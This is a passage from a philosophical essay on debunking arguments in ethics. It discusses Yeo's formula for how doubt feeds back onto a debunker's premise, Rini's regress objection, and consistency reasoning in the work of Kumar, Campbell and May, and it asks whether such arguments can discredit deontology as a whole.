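Push is a strange choice for a basis set, though, because personal force does affect judgments about it. A judgment can also be stable without being reliable, like the reading of a stuck thermometer. Requiring that the basis set have no flaw for which we already have evidence is more reasonable than either of the two demands Yeo considers. Judgments about Push fail that test, while judgments about promises pass it, though partly because experimenters have studied them much less.

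The choice would also limit which judgments a debunker can discredit next. If she relies on judgments about Push to discredit intuitions about Loop, she can't then join Greene in discrediting judgments about Push, unless she finds a new basis for her first argument.

### How much doubt comes back?

If the basis set does resemble the target judgments, a debunking argument casts some doubt on its own premise. Yeo uses a simple formula to show that this need not cancel the argument. He treats justification as something we can add and subtract, and uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

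- *D* is the strength of the debunking argument. It tells us how much justification the target judgments lose for each unit the premise gains.
- *S* is the effect of similarity. It tells us how much the basis set loses for each unit the target judgments lose.
- *B* is the support that the basis set gives the premise. It tells us how much the premise loses for each unit the basis set loses.

Suppose we become more justified, by 0.1, in believing that order is irrelevant. The intuition about Loop then loses 0.1 × *D*. The basis set loses 0.1 × *D* × *S*, and this takes 0.1 × *D* × *S* × *B* away from the premise. The premise is left with a gain of:

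0.1 − 0.1 × *D* × *S* × *B*

The gain disappears only if all three numbers are 1. If *D* is 0.5, *S* is 0.7 and *B* is 1, the premise loses 0.035 of the gain and keeps 0.065.

Yeo stops after one round, but we can take his calculation further. Once the premise has lost 0.035, it does less damage to the intuition about Loop, so the basis set recovers slightly and the premise regains about 0.012. It then loses about 0.004, and the changes keep shrinking until the gain settles at 0.1 / (1 + *D* × *S* × *B*), which is 0.1 / 1.35, or about 0.074. The intuition about Loop then loses 0.037 in total, compared with 0.05 if no doubt had come back.

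If all three numbers are 1, the premise endlessly loses and regains the entire gain. In *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katzke describes a similar instability in one response to Street's global argument. Most objectivists believe that what is right differs from what helped our ancestors reproduce, which gives them a reason to think that evolution has misled us. If they respond by giving up their moral beliefs, they give up this belief too and lose that reason, so they take their beliefs back and the problem returns.

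Nobody can measure *D*, *S* or *B*, so the formula only illustrates how doubt might spread. Aiming for a weaker argument, with a lower *D*, would not help a debunker, although Yeo suggests it as a way to reduce the feedback. With *S* at 0.7 and *B* at 1, the intuition about Loop ends up losing about 0.059 if *D* is 1, and only 0.037 if *D* is 0.5. She does better to find a basis set that is less like her target. If *D* is 1 and she can reduce *S* to 0.1, the intuition loses about 0.091.

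Rini could also object that the formula assumes the premise has initially gained some justification. She says that debunkers "never acquire suitable grounds" for their premise, because they never finish checking what supports it. If she is right, there is no initial gain of 0.1. The formula addresses the objection that the argument undermines itself, but not the objection that its premise never gains any justification.

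### Does every check need another check?

To answer that objection, Yeo has to show that people may rely on judgments they haven't finished checking. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Katia Vavova. An optometrist uses her own eyes to test a patient's eyesight. Someone else could test hers, but he would have to rely on his own eyes, and so on. It doesn't follow that optometrists should stop testing eyesight.

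Katzke discusses Vavova's distinction between two principles. According to the first, you cannot rationally keep a belief if you have good reason to think it is mistaken. According to the second, you cannot rationally keep a belief if you have *no* good reason to think it is true, and a good reason must not rely on anything in question. Vavova thinks the second principle leads to skepticism about everything, because any reason we have to trust our senses relies on them. Parfit makes the same point with a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about the time. We could not give him that proof, but this is no reason to think the clock is wrong.

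Rini can accept all this. She says debunkers need to check their basis set because they have just learned that similar judgments are unreliable, which is a reason to think the basis set may be mistaken. In the same way, a driver who has been misreading road signs at dusk should double-check the house numbers. But this makes her challenge only as strong as the resemblance between the basis set and the target judgments. If they aren't very similar, her challenge becomes the skeptic's demand for endless proof, which would count against every moral argument, not just debunking.

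A patient who doubts the optometrist can walk up to a distant sign and see whether she read it correctly, but Yeo concedes that when we debunk a moral judgment, we only check it against other moral judgments and never confirm that any of them is accurate. He still thinks it is worthwhile to make our judgments consistent with one another and with the evidence.

Agreement among moral judgments is better evidence when the judgments have different causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you learn that a chemical the government put in the water has affected all your moral judgments. If those judgments agreed with one another, the chemical might be the reason. This gives a debunker another reason to use a varied basis set.

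### Treating like cases alike

Yeo's last answer is that a debunking argument does not need an opponent who must defend its premise. Anyone who believes that order is irrelevant and also trusts her intuition about Loop faces a conflict among her own beliefs when she learns about the experiments. That conflict remains even if the person who pointed it out could never finish justifying his premises.

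Kumar and Campbell had already developed this way of using experiments in *On the Normative Significance of Experimental Moral Psychology* (2012). They argue that research can show that we judge two cases differently because of a difference that doesn't matter morally. Kumar and May connect the idea with consistency reasoning, which means treating like cases alike. In their example, Frank already condemns dog fighting, and Dana tries to persuade him that factory farming is also wrong by pointing out that it harms animals in much the same way. Frank can condemn both, accept both, or look for a relevant difference. If he admits there is none and still treats the two differently, he is inconsistent.

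Experiments suit this kind of reasoning. A moral belief usually has too many causes for psychologists to identify them all, but they can change one detail of a case and see whether people's judgments change. Slightly reworded, Kumar and May's schema is:

1. A certain difference is the main reason why someone judges two similar cases differently.
2. That difference is morally irrelevant.
3. So she is unjustified in holding at least one of the two judgments.

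They illustrate it with a study of judges who decided whether prisoners should get parole. The judges granted about 65 percent of applications shortly after a meal and almost none just before one. Hunger has nothing to do with whether a prisoner deserves parole. Popular accounts often conclude that hungry judges are too harsh, but it may be that well-fed judges are too lenient. The study shows only that they should treat similar prisoners alike. (Kumar and May add that an argument like this should not depend on a single study.)

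Psychologists may also misdescribe the difference. Someone who supports affirmative action for Black people but not for white people may appear to be responding to skin color. If she is really responding to a history of mistreatment, premise 2 is much less plausible.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a premise that is very hard to reject. Nadelhoffer and Feltz found in 2008 that people judge a dilemma differently when they imagine themselves in it than when they imagine someone else in it. Hardly anyone would say that an act is wrong for other people but not for themselves in the same circumstances.

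Premise 2 is still a moral judgment, and a psychologist could ask where it comes from. But the person with the conflicting beliefs already accepts it, so nobody has to prove it to her. If she rejects it, she has to accept that hunger or order matters. Katzke recommends the same strategy to Street. Vavova objects that Street cannot discredit all moral beliefs while relying on the belief that what is right differs from what helped our ancestors reproduce. Katzke answers that Street needs only to show that objectivists who hold this belief face a problem, whether or not the belief is true.

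An argument of this kind works only on people who accept its premise. As Katzke notes, an objectivist who thought that the right act is whatever gives an evolutionary advantage would escape Street's argument. Similarly, Greene can't point out an inconsistency in someone who sincerely believes that personal force matters.

### Which judgment should give way?

Rini could reply that finding a conflict doesn't tell us how to resolve it. If we have to find out which of our judgments is more reliable, we may need further moral judgments, and the regress could start again. Yeo tentatively proposes that a debunking argument succeeds when two conditions hold:

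- We are more justified in trusting the basis set than in trusting the target judgments.
- Our justification for trusting the basis set is above a certain threshold.

The argument about Loop meets both conditions if learning does not explain the order effect. We have much better reason to believe that order is irrelevant than to trust a verdict on an unusual case that divides people. The parole decisions are different because knowing that hunger is irrelevant doesn't give us more reason to trust the lenient decisions than the harsh ones.

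The threshold exists because we shouldn't use a weak judgment to discredit a slightly weaker one. If you learn that your optometrist was drunk when she told you that you were colorblind, you may reasonably keep trusting your eyes. Yeo says that Kumar and Campbell similarly object that Greene's argument against deontology relies on judgments whose reliability is controversial.

Yeo doesn't say where the threshold lies or how to compare the justification of two judgments. In practice, people will probably compare how confident they feel, and a deontologist and a utilitarian will often get different results. Still, his proposal shows why a debunker doesn't need an endless series of checks, only a basis set that is sufficiently justified and better justified than what she attacks.

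Rini's view is closer to Yeo's than their dispute suggests. She tells Marshall that selective debunking is "not a good tool for handling disagreement". But she also describes someone who values equality and learns from psychologists that her behavior and spontaneous judgments often fall short of it. Rini thinks this discovery should probably disturb this person, because it matters whether she is who she takes herself to be. Yeo has the same kind of internal conflict in mind. Rini and Yeo differ over whether one person can use such a conflict in an argument with another. Yeo seems right that this is possible when both people already accept the premise, as nearly everyone does in the case of order.

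### What can a critic of a whole theory rely on?

Discrediting deontology as a whole is harder. The critic needs premises that deontologists accept, or that she can defend without assuming utilitarianism, and those premises have to count against much more than a few verdicts on trolley cases.

Pointing to factual mistakes does little to debunk an ethical theory. Someone may wrongly believe that beetles feel pain, or doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley, but a deontologist can get all the facts right and still object to pushing him in front of it. Mistakes about pain matter at least as much to utilitarians, who have to know who is suffering to decide what to do, but these mistakes affect how they apply their theory, not whether it is true.

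Conceptual intuitions don't help her much either. Deontologists and utilitarians can both accept that the order of the cases is irrelevant, and that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. A rule against using people as means satisfies both requirements, because whether someone uses a person as a means is a fact about the case. The critic therefore needs judgments with more moral content:

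| Judgment in the basis set | Would deontologists accept it? | What it could help to discredit |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the cases is irrelevant | Yes | Verdicts that change with the order, such as some of those on Loop |
| Personal force is irrelevant | Usually | The practice of condemning the pole but allowing the trapdoor |
| Suffering is bad | Yes | Judgments that ignore suffering altogether |
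| It is wrong to break a promise for a trivial gain | Yes | Processes that often approve of doing so |
| Only well-being matters in itself | No | Most of what distinguishes deontology |

A critic can use the judgments that deontologists accept to discredit only a little of their theory, and the judgment that would discredit most of it assumes what is in dispute. To discredit the whole theory, she must also attack intuitions about promises, but then she can no longer keep the judgment about promises in her basis set, the judgments on which her argument relies.

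A debunker could proceed in stages, first using judgments about promises to discredit some verdicts on trolley cases, and later turning to promises themselves. This works if her earlier premise has other support. The premise that order is irrelevant, for example, would still be supported even if she discredited every judgment about promises. But if her premise rested mainly on those judgments, discrediting them would undermine it, and the trolley verdicts would no longer be discredited.

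Each stage also adds a chance of error. Suppose a debunker needs ten premises to discredit ten groups of intuitions, and each premise has an independent 95 percent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. One premise might easily meet Yeo's conditions even when the ten together do not.

A varied target also makes feedback more likely, because the basis set will probably resemble some part of it. If *D* and *S* are both 0.9 and *B* is 1, a gain of 0.1 for the premise shrinks to 0.019 after one round and eventually settles at about 0.055. A critic of a theory can therefore accept a good deal of feedback and still have an argument. Her more serious problem is finding a premise that applies to the whole theory.

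Pointing out inconsistencies does not solve this problem. Kumar and Campbell conclude that Greene's research, if accurate, undermines attempts to reconcile people's opposing verdicts on trolley cases, but that he fails to debunk deontology. A deontologist who condemns pushing someone off a footbridge with a pole but allows dropping him through a trapdoor can become consistent by condemning both, which makes her theory stricter.

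To lead a deontologist toward utilitarianism, a critic would need many pairs of cases in which the deontologist is more confident of the verdict a utilitarian would give. Kumar and May suggest one such pair, based on Singer's comparison of a child drowning in front of you with starving children far away. Most people are surer that they must save the drowning child than that they may ignore the others. But distance alone does not seem to explain why people treat the two cases differently. Even if it did, a deontologist could accept a duty to help the distant children without concluding that only well-being matters.

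De Lazari-Radek and Singer are in a better position to answer Rini, even though their argument against egoism targets a general principle. Most egoists can accept the argument's premise that what helped our ancestors reproduce is not a guide to what we have reason to do, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer can argue that an egoist's own beliefs conflict. But Kahane's objection still applies, because the same premise casts doubt on the belief that pain is bad.

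O'Neill would also question whether they should begin with evolution. She imagines Marta, who learned her mathematical methods from a mystic. The mystic usually teaches nonsense, but by luck the methods Marta learned are reliable. We need to consider who taught her only if we can't tell whether the methods work by examining them directly. In the same way, O'Neill thinks, we should first examine the mental processes that now produce a moral belief, and turn to their evolutionary history only if that leaves us unsure. With egoism it may well leave us unsure, since there is no agreed test of whether our concern for ourselves is a good guide to what we have reason to do.
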